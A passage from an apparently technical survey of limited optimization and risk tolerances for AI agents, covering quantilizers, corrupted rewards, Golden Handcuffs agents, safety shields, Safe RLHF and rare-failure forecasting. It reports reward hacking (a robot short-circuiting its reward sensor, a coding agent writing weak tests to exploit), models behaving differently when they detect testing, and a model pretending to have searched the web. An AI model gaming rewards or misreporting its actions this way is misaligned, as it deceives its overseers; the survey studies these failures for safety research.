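| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 95.1 | 89.9 |
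| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 100.5 | 48.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 110 | −410 |
| 0.0001 | certain | 200 | −5,000 |

Here c is 0.52, because one delivery in 10,000 has an error of 5,200 points. A designer who accepts an average error of 5.2 points gets q = 0.1, which happens to be close to the best setting.

The score goes up at every step down the table, so a designer who watches only the score will keep lowering q, even though the robot gets worse between 0.1 and 0.01. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because the designer can adjust a parameter in a way that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. To set q properly, the designer has to know c, which in this example comes entirely from something couriers do once in 10,000 deliveries.

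### Hidden gains

The cost guarantee assumes that the utility function leaves out only bad things. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. Human demonstrations serve as the base distribution, and their average implicit reward is at least −k. If the implicit reward of an action is never above c, which now stands for the largest hidden gain, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

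U_q − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

where U_q is its expected explicit reward. For the courier robot at q = 0.1, U_q is 95.1, k is 0.52 and c is zero, so the guarantee is 89.9, the same as in the table. Now suppose some deliveries could have hidden benefits worth up to 10 points. The last term is then 90, and the guarantee falls to about zero.

Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden losses. If couriers do a lot of unrecorded harm and a similar amount of unrecorded good, the two roughly cancel in the average. The quantilizer may then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, since it can't tell them apart. MIRI describes the same weakness in cases where ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value.

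Carey shows that if the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain maximizing or plain imitation offers a better guarantee than anything in between. If it has neither limit, only imitation offers any guarantee. He also warns against the common compromise of maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. An agent that does this usually settles on one action, and when very many actions are available, that action may be so rare in the demonstrations that they provide almost no evidence of how much it lowers the implicit reward.

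He tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. A car meant to cross a hill earned reward for being far to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for its score, even when it trapped the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilizers got higher true scores than agents that maximized the flawed reward. But they did clearly better than imitation only with the hopper, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball.

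A shortage of training data may explain part of this. Carey built each quantilizer by training a network on the best fraction q of the recorded runs. At q = 0.01, that leaves about 38 runs of the hopper and four of pinball.

### Many steps

Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons 20 times, and at each step one of the buttons earns a point. The highest-scoring sequence also opens a gas valve. Humans press at random, so they enter that sequence about once in a million tries (1 in 2²⁰).

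A robot that quantilizes each press separately with q = 0.5 always picks the button that earns the point, so it scores 20 and opens the valve every time. Each press becomes at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the whole sequence becomes 2²⁰ times as likely. A sequence of n separately quantilized steps can become (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. At q = 0.1, this factor reaches a million after six steps.

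If the robot instead quantilizes whole sequences with q = 0.5, it opens the valve at most twice in a million tries. But it also gains little, because the better half of random sequences averages only 11.8 points, against 10 for a human. To score 20 reliably, it would need a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee would then allow it to open the valve every time.

Compounding matters only when harm depends on a combination of steps. If each press does its own harm and the harms add up, as with wear on the buttons, a robot that quantilizes every press does at most 1/q times the base's total harm.

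Kosoy, whose delegating agent appeared above, extended quantilization to sequential decisions on an assumption of this second kind. In her version, every state has an unknown penalty, and the agent looks for a policy that maximizes

average reward − η · (largest ratio of visits)

For each state, the ratio is the agent's discounted time there divided by the base policy's. The parameter η, measured in reward, sets the penalty for departing from the base policy. At η = 0.5, a policy that triples the time spent in some state loses 1.5 points per step, and one that copies the base policy loses 0.5, so the departure has to earn at least 1 extra point per step to be worthwhile.

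The ratio compares total visits, so it doesn't compound from step to step. Kosoy (2018) proves in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that an algorithm can find the exact best policy in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. But the button robot meets the assumption that the penalty for opening the valve belongs to a state only if each state records every press so far, and 20 presses already require about two million states.

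Kosoy also proposed combining this with her delegating agent, whose advisor must never enter a trap. The advisor's behavior would serve as the base policy, which the agent would learn. The advisor could then occasionally make a fatal mistake, but the regret bound would compare the agent with the best quantilizing policy instead of the best policy overall. The bound would also grow in proportion to how often the advisor falls into traps. She listed this as planned work in 2018.

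### Corrupted rewards

A quantilizer can also work without a model of human behavior, by picking at random among situations that look good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, because this short-circuits its reward sensor. A robot that maximizes reward would therefore stay in the shower forever.

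Their agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so δ here is a level of reward and not a failure probability. The analysis makes three assumptions:

- At most m of the N states have a corrupted reward.
- The agent can reach any state from any other and can stay wherever it likes.
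- Good states are common. For every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

At least (1 − δ)N states then qualify, and at most m of those are corrupt. The agent lands on a corrupt one with probability at most m/((1 − δ)N), and otherwise earns at least δ per step. Its average regret per step is therefore at most

1 − δ · (1 − m/((1 − δ)N))

Suppose one state in a thousand is corrupt.

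| Threshold δ | Chance of a corrupt state (at most) | Regret per step (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0.11 |
| 0.968 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 100% | 1 |

A low threshold makes the agent settle for mediocre states, while a high one leaves too few candidate states whose observed reward is accurate. The best choice is δ = 1 − √(m/N), which gives 0.968 here. Under the same assumptions, regret can be close to 1 for agents that maximize either the observed reward or an estimate of the true reward based on it.

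Acting at random now and then doesn't help when many different actions lead to the shower, because the agent will mostly end up there. The quantilizer is safer because it chooses evenly among destinations, however many routes lead to each.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0. Up to four good tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and the rest gave 0.1. With four good tiles, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. An agent that picks at random among the five tiles with the highest observed reward would average 0.72. But it would end up on the corrupt tile permanently in one run out of five, a risk of total failure that the average doesn't show.

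With a single good tile, the average true reward was 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2, but only 0.05 at 0.8, the value the formula gives. No tile's reward lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so both thresholds should select the same two tiles, and the theory doesn't explain the difference. The grid also violates the third assumption, since most of its tiles have low rewards.

The formula requires m, the number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues leave open the question of when an agent could instead adjust δ as it gains experience. Their impossibility result suggests that observed rewards alone wouldn't be enough for this. For any environment, they construct a second one with the same observed rewards but with each true reward r replaced by 1 − r. The agent has the same experience in both, so it can't tell from that experience which rewards are corrupt.

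If the robot can ask someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth, it doesn't have to rely on the sensor in the shower. When more than 2m different states provide reports about the same state, and at most m of them are corrupt, a majority vote gives the right answer. The agent can then learn the true rewards and no longer needs the threshold.

### A target range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent an acceptable range of results instead of something to maximize. For example, the agent might be told to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Their algorithm turns the range for the whole task into a range for each possible next step, so that the expected totals always fall within the original range.

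The width of the range is the tolerance. A wide range leaves the agent many acceptable actions, and the designer can use that freedom to make the agent prefer cautious ones. This design needs an accurate model of a finite environment in which no state recurs, but it doesn't need a trusted base distribution. Only the expected totals have to fall inside the range, so an agent told to buy ten apples could buy none half the time and twenty the other half.

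### Golden Handcuffs

An agent can also decide when to stop optimizing based on how unfamiliar its situation is. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is a large number the designer chooses.

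After a long run of good rewards, such an agent can lose far more than it can gain. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.8 if it carries on, and a new plan would raise this to 1. With L = 1,000, it rejects the plan if the chance of ending up at −1,000 forever is above about 1 in 5,000.

Whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over for that step. As in the mentor designs above, the mentor can be a person or another policy that the designers trust. If the agent gives probability p to permanent rewards of −L, its predicted value is at most 1 − p(L + 1), so a p of 2/(L + 1) is enough for the mentor to take over. That is about 0.2 percent for L = 1,000 and two in a million for L = 1,000,000. The threshold stays fixed at −1, so raising L lowers the probability that is enough to trigger a handover.

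The mentors also take over at random so the agent can learn from them. At step t this happens with probability t^(−1/3), and the mentor stays in charge for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. The share of time under a mentor approaches zero slowly. With γ = 0.99, it is about 70 percent around step one million and about 4 percent around step one trillion.

### How performance depends on L

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. At each step, they measure the gap between the value the agent can expect from there and the value a mentor could expect from the same point. They bound the sum of the squared gaps over T steps by several terms, one of which is

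6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3)

Values lie between 0 and 1, so a typical gap of 0.1 means an average squared gap of 0.01. The table shows how long a run must be before this one term guarantees an average squared gap that small.

| L | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |

If L is ten times as large, the required run is roughly a million times as long. Another term grows like L³ but doesn't grow with T. The number of safety handovers has a separate limit, proportional to L and to the length of the true environment's description. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and a description of 1,000 bits, this limit is about 69 million steps.

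The paper describes the regret as growing like T^(2/3), up to a small addition to the exponent, but that rate applies to the number of steps with a sizable gap. The plain sum of the gaps is closer to regret in the usual sense, and for that sum the bound on squares implies only a rate of about T^(5/6), which is still sublinear.

Both values are measured from the agent's current situation, so there is no gap between them once the agent has ruined everything, and safety requires a separate theorem.

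### Which events a given L covers

The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognize from the agent's record of its actions, observations and rewards. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

then the agent's own optimizing policy never brings about E before a mentor has done so. C is a constant that depends on the programming language, and the theorem gives no value for it.

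The proof relies on how many hypotheses the agent considers. One of them is that the world continues exactly as before until E happens, after which every reward is −L. No experience before the first E can count against this hypothesis, so its probability stays at or above 2^(−K), up to a constant factor. If L is large enough, an action that triggers E would lower the predicted value to −1. The optimizing policy acts only when some action keeps the value above −1, so it picks such an action rather than one that triggers E.

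Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L required. Ignoring the constant, an event that takes 20 bits to describe requires an L of about a million. An event that takes 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of plain text, requires about 10³⁰¹. A program that recognizes when the agent has seriously harmed somebody would surely be longer than that. A designer who sets L high enough to cover such an event therefore raises the performance bound far beyond the length of any possible run.

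The protection also weakens with repetition. The optimizing policy may bring about E for the nth time only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K − C)

If the right-hand side is 100, the mentors must have caused E at least nine times before the agent may do it. This is reassuring if the mentors never cause E, but if a mentor keeps making the same mistake, the agent will eventually learn to make it too. Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that each mentor takes over in situations that other policies created, so designers would have to study whether even a careful mentor can avoid every bad event.

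The theorem applies to both good and bad novelty. If the mentors have never cured a certain disease, and a short program can recognize the cure, a large enough L prevents the agent from being the first to find it. The agent is also uncomputable, since nobody can run a calculation over every possible program. And it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor may be unable to prevent this.

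Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an earlier pessimistic agent in 2020. Its parameter sets how many world models the agent considers, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose three models predict values of 1, 0.8 and 0 for a plan, and the third model is very unlikely. The agent values the plan at 0.8 if it considers only the first two models, and at 0 if it also considers the third. The Golden Handcuffs agent instead weights an unlikely disaster by its probability, but treats the disaster as enormously bad. Ebtekar and Cohen describe this newer agent as simpler. It has a guaranteed rate of learning and can draw on several mentors, whereas the 2020 proof shows only that the agent eventually catches up with one mentor. The newer agent's safety bound is also tighter, because the 2020 bound gets worse as the environment becomes more complex.

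### The loss of performance

Limiting optimization can reduce performance, perhaps by more than developers will accept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, calls for more experiments to find out how much performance several safer designs lose and whether they can be made competitive. For quantilizers, the loss is easy to quantify because the ceiling on probabilities applies to successes as well as disasters. If people solve a problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them solves it at most once in ten million. People often most want a powerful AI system for problems that they almost never solve themselves.

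The loss is much smaller when ordinary behavior is already decent. If the scores of human attempts follow a bell curve, the top 1 percent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the top one in a million average 4.9. Moving from the first setting to the second less than doubles the improvement but makes the bound on hidden costs 10,000 times looser.

Part of the performance that a quantilizer gives up may also be worthless. In Carey's games and on Everitt and colleagues' grid, the maximizers got high observed rewards but low true ones. Everitt and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored about 20 percent more than a winning strategy. A quantilizer that gave up that 20 percent could choose from many ways of winning the race.

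Designers could also limit optimization only where it is dangerous. MIRI describes a version of quantilization that requires low impact within a restricted domain but not overall. Or designers could start from a more capable base, such as the ordinary outputs of a trained AI model. The limit on how much the agent can multiply the base's success rate would then apply to a higher rate, but the designers would have to trust the model as they would have trusted people in its place.

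Shah and colleagues discuss a method in which an overseer rates each step of the agent's work by how sensible it looks, and the agent learns to maximize only the rating of its current step. Without this method, a coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write weak ones that its later code can easily exploit. The overseer gives weak tests a low rating even without noticing the scheme, because they don't look useful. In experiments with language-model agents, the method prevented such multi-step schemes. Shah and colleagues write that researchers had not tried most of the related methods on frontier systems.

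*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues on safety grounds that developers need to limit optimization as a matter of principle, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the model. It claims that pushing a system hard enough towards an imperfect goal eventually makes it harmful and then uncontrollable, and that nobody can locate either point in advance. But that also means developers can't tell how early to stop. The courier robot was at its best at q = 0.1 and had lost nearly half its value by q = 0.01, and its scores didn't show where to stop.

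## Failure probabilities over many decisions

A quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions it has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one disaster.

### From one decision to many

If each of n decisions fails with probability δ, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ

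If the decisions depend on each other, the chance of at least one failure is still at most nδ, the sum of the separate chances. This is the union bound. The table uses δ = 0.0001.

| Decisions | Chance of a failure if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | vacuous |

The two columns are nearly equal when nδ is small. To keep the chance of any failure over a million decisions at 1 percent, a developer needs a δ of about one in 100 million.

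The union bound is exact when no two failures happen together. At the other extreme, suppose 10,000 copies of a model each make one decision with a 0.01 percent chance of failure, and a shared flaw makes either all of them fail or none. The chance of at least one failure is then also 0.01 percent. The expected number of failures is still one, as it is for independent decisions, because all 10,000 copies fail together. A limit on the chance of at least one failure is therefore easier to meet for systems that fail all at once.

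The formula for independent decisions also gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one failure if each decision has at most a δ chance of failing *given that all the earlier ones succeeded*. Testing an agent only from fresh starts doesn't establish that condition. For example, a delivery robot with a slowly draining battery may have a tiny failure rate in the first hour and a large one in the tenth.

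### Dividing a fixed risk over time

No constant δ above zero works for a system that makes independent decisions forever, since the chance of at least one failure approaches 100 percent. A designer can instead give each step its own allowance ε_t and shrink the allowances fast enough that they add up to a fixed total ε. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, suggest

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²) for t = 0, 1, 2, …

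Here ε is the allowed probability that the agent ever breaks a safety rule. The first step gets 61 percent of ε, and the first ten steps together get 94 percent. With ε = 0.01, the allowed failure probability is 0.6 percent at the first step and about 6 in 10 million at the hundredth.

RECREG trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy solely to stay safe. Before each action, a "shield" calculates the probability that the agent would ever break the rule if it took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy. If this probability is below ε_t, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy selects the action.

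The bound in the paper's first theorem is too low because it doesn't add the backup policy's own risk at the start to the risk from the allowances. The theorem says the total risk is at most ε if the allowances sum to at most ε and the backup policy's initial risk is below ε. Suppose ε is 1 percent and the robot's first move carries a 0.9 percent risk whatever it does. After that, the backup policy could park the robot safely forever, but the shield lets the task policy use up the later allowances, which sum to about 0.4 percent, so the total risk is about 1.3 percent. The total never exceeds 2ε, and it is at most ε if the allowances sum to ε minus the backup policy's initial risk.

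For a run of known length T, a designer can set every step's allowance to ε/T. Goodall and Belardinelli find this usually too cautious. With ε = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the shield blocks any action with a risk above 1 in 100,000, even if the robot would take no other risk during the run. They prefer to keep a running balance of the risk still allowed. After each step, the agent subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation and adjusts the balance to reflect that no violation occurred. Subtracting the action's whole future risk would count the same risk twice, once when the agent acted and again when the danger arrived.

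In each of four small environments with known dynamics, RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the budget among the possible next states. Each method met the safety target in all but one environment. RECREG's measured safety was 95.1 percent where the target was 96 percent, and ProbShield's was 98.5 percent where the target was 99 percent. Both shortfalls were within the reported margins of error.

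If the agent has to learn the dynamics, each safety check can itself be wrong with some probability δ_t, and these probabilities add up too. With a constant δ_t of 0.0001, the guarantee becomes vacuous after 10,000 steps. Shrinking allowances also require more data. The theorem requires the agent to have tried each action in each state a minimum number of times, and this minimum grows with the inverse square of the allowance. By the hundredth step the allowance is 10,000 times smaller than at the first, so the minimum is 100 million times larger.

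### The evidence that a small risk requires

A small risk limit can also keep an agent from learning what it needs to perform well. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies controllers whose chance of *any* safety violation during a run of T steps is at most 1/T², or one in a million when T = 1,000. The limit must hold under every model of the system that is plausible at the start. The paper measures regret against a safe controller that knows the true model.

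In a favorable example, a car repeatedly drives toward a wall 50 metres away, and its reward is its initial speed. Its brakes can slow it at an unknown rate between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. On the first run it starts at 20 metres per second, which is safe even with the weakest brakes, and brakes fully. Each run gives a noisy measurement of this rate, so the controller can raise the initial speed as its lower estimate of the rate rises. If the true rate is 8 metres per second squared, the initial speed approaches 28 metres per second. Regret over T runs grows no faster than √(T log T), which is sublinear.

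This works because the safe action is also informative, a condition Saligrama calls "alignment" (unrelated to AI alignment). It also requires that the controller can repeat the experiment from the same starting point.

In another example, where no such experiment exists, a machine earns reward for each command, and stronger commands earn more. A healthy machine can run at full power forever, but a worn one has a fixed heat budget. A noisy sensor helps tell the two apart, and stronger commands make its readings clearer. The controller must stay within the worn machine's budget until it has good evidence that the machine is healthy, but this limits how much evidence it can collect.

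The controller needs about 2 ln T nats of evidence for a run of T steps, or about 14 nats for a thousand steps and 28 for a million. (One nat multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by about 2.7.) If the heat budget provides only 2 nats, then in long runs the controller loses at least about 7 percent of the reward available from a healthy machine, so its regret grows linearly with T. With a fixed risk limit of 1 percent, about 5 nats would be enough for a run of any length. A stricter limit requires only slightly more evidence, but if the limit keeps tightening as runs get longer, the evidence needed eventually exceeds any fixed supply.

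This controller can learn a little before it commits, unlike the agent that had to choose between Heaven and Hell. Saligrama notes that the bound need not apply if the safety rule caps the total amount of violation instead of the chance of any violation. In one simpler learning problem, such a cap allows enough exploration for nearly optimal performance.

### Average, per-input and tail limits

Penalty limits with the same numerical value can also permit very different behavior. Suppose a chatbot receives a penalty of 100 points for a harmful answer and none for any other answer, and the limit is 1 point.

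| What must be at most 1 | What the limit permits |
|---|---|
| Average cost over all prompts | 1 percent of all answers may be harmful |
| Average cost for each prompt | Each prompt may get a harmful answer 1 percent of the time |
| Average cost of the worst 5 percent of answers | 0.05 percent of all answers may be harmful |
| Cost of every answer | No answer may be harmful |

If 1 percent of prompts come from people in a crisis, a chatbot could give every one of them a harmful answer and still meet a limit on its average failure rate across all prompts. A limit on the failure probability for each prompt rules this out.

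The limit on the worst 5 percent is a tail constraint on what statisticians call the conditional value at risk. It allows only a twentieth as many harmful answers as the limit on the overall average. But those answers can all go to the same people, so a prompt that makes up one in 2,000 requests could get a harmful answer every time. Neither the per-prompt limit nor the tail limit implies the other.

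### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A single comparison mixes judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to judge the two separately and trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

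They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they settled for a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The designer chooses d, which sets the limit on average cost. During training, an automatic penalty rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below it. Three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful in human evaluations.

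A larger d makes this constraint stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which uses a fixed penalty instead, writes the older method's constraint as average cost ≤ d, so a larger d makes the constraint looser in that version.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, point out that very safe answers can offset harmful ones when the limit applies to average cost, which they call "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of d = 0.

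The scale of the costs makes this worse. In Dai and colleagues' cost model, an answer with cost C has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−C) of being harmful. That probability is about 0.005 percent at a cost of −10 and about 99 percent at a cost of 5. Lowering the safe answer's cost from −10 to −20 therefore makes almost no difference to safety, but it lets the harmful answer's cost rise by 10 points.

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, counts every negative cost as zero, so safe answers earn no credit. The table shows the cost model's average costs and the share of answers it scored at zero or less.

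| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% |

With Safe RLHF, the smaller model's average was well below zero, but nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe. RePO did better without making either model less helpful, but it didn't meet its stated goal of making every answer safe. Its penalty can grow without limit in theory, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable, so enough helpfulness can still outweigh a small amount of harm.

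These percentages also depend on the judge and the prompts. When GPT-4 judged the Alpaca models on mostly different prompts, it rated 51 percent of answers as safe for the model trained with Safe RLHF and 72 percent for the one trained with RePO.

### High-confidence and distributional versions

Safe RLHF also doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, because training uses a finite sample. Chittepu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with the Seldonian framework, in which a machine learning algorithm must satisfy a constraint with a probability that the user specifies. The algorithm typically tests a candidate model on data held back from training and rejects it if the test doesn't give enough confidence that the model meets the constraint.

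As with Vignola and colleagues' learner, the guarantee covers only the average cost. A model with costs of −10 and 5 on two equally common prompts has an average below zero, so a larger test would only make it pass with greater confidence.

RAD, a 2026 follow-up, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it as a "distributional dominance constraint". Under the usual form of such a constraint, the new model may exceed any given cost no more often than a reference model does. Very safe answers then can't offset harmful ones, though a poor reference model makes the constraint lenient.

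### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model gets through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np), which falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore

p ≤ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 300 independent trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is at most about one in a hundred, and three billion support a claim of at most about one in a billion. If one trial fails, the same claims require about 470 trials and 4.7 billion trials.

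A limit on the chance of any failure is much harder to meet over many uses, because the risk accumulates. Keeping that chance to at most 1 percent over a million uses requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million. Showing such a rate by this method takes 300 million trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of uses in deployment.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. A thousand slight variations on one prompt don't count as a thousand independent trials. A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled 5.4 percent of the real conversations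 as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of the records in every group of traditional tests.

A method developed at OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks it for misbehavior. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced that the company had started using the method before releases.

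After each release, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with what happened. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehavior, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

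For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But among the 11 types of misbehavior whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than that assumption for eight. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools worked. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

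The 3/n rule still applies to replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 percent.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test can yield more information if it measures how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each query an elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. With probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for n queries, the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

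1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from a few dangerous queries, and a larger deployment is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest failure probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold, so their method predicts that it will keep halving at that rate, giving 10⁻² for ten thousand queries and 10⁻¹ for a hundred thousand. In practice, the method fits the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

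The researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time with 900 test queries and a deployment of 90,000. Across all settings, the average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, so some of the errors must have been enormous. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

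The extrapolation assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the trend among the ten worst test queries continues among rarer, worse queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only up to deployments about a thousand times as large as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that directly would require the large-scale testing that the method is meant to avoid.

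Measuring a small elicitation probability by repeated sampling is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, speed it up with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model and correct for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of one. With this method, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

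Testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the requests that it would eventually answer harmfully. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. The risk also depends on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, a rewording that wasn't designed to trick the model raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28 percent. A model may therefore meet a per-prompt limit for one wording and far exceed it for another with the same meaning.

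Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a probability as low as one in 8 million. They also used the estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were accurate. But the researchers had split 25 rewordings of each request at random between the test set and the "deployment" set, so most of the unseen queries were new wordings of requests already in the test set. The method also requires access to a model's weights, which outside testers don't have for most leading models.

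*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a method that estimates how likely a model is to give an extreme answer, using only its outputs. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers and generates similar prompts from them, then repeats this until some answers pass a chosen threshold. If it keeps the top tenth three times and a fifth of the final answers pass, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

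Eshra and colleagues applied the method to answers that run on far too long and to endless repetition. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate, and all 12 models they tested showed some of this behavior, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the random prompts are strings of tokens chosen with the help of another language model, and the estimates vary substantially depending on which model is used. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk of a deployment by using such an estimate as δ in 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

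## How people choose the numbers

The theorems above show what follows from a given tolerance, but whoever applies them must choose its value. Researchers often copy the value from earlier papers. Engineers and regulators more often start from a risk that people already accept or an amount of harm they would tolerate in a year.

### The cost limit of 25

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019. In these environments, a robot has to complete a task while avoiding hazardous areas and fragile objects. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. The paper tested several learning algorithms with the average total cost per episode limited to 25, so the robot could behave unsafely in an average of up to 2.5 percent of its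 steps.

Ray and colleagues give no reason for choosing 25. They call such a threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", and their software doesn't set one because they regard the choice as the designer's job. Other researchers adopted the number anyway, and Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, still used a limit of 25 for every task they took from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym. In the navigation tasks, the limit applies to events such as entering a hazardous area, and in the running tasks it applies to steps above a speed limit.

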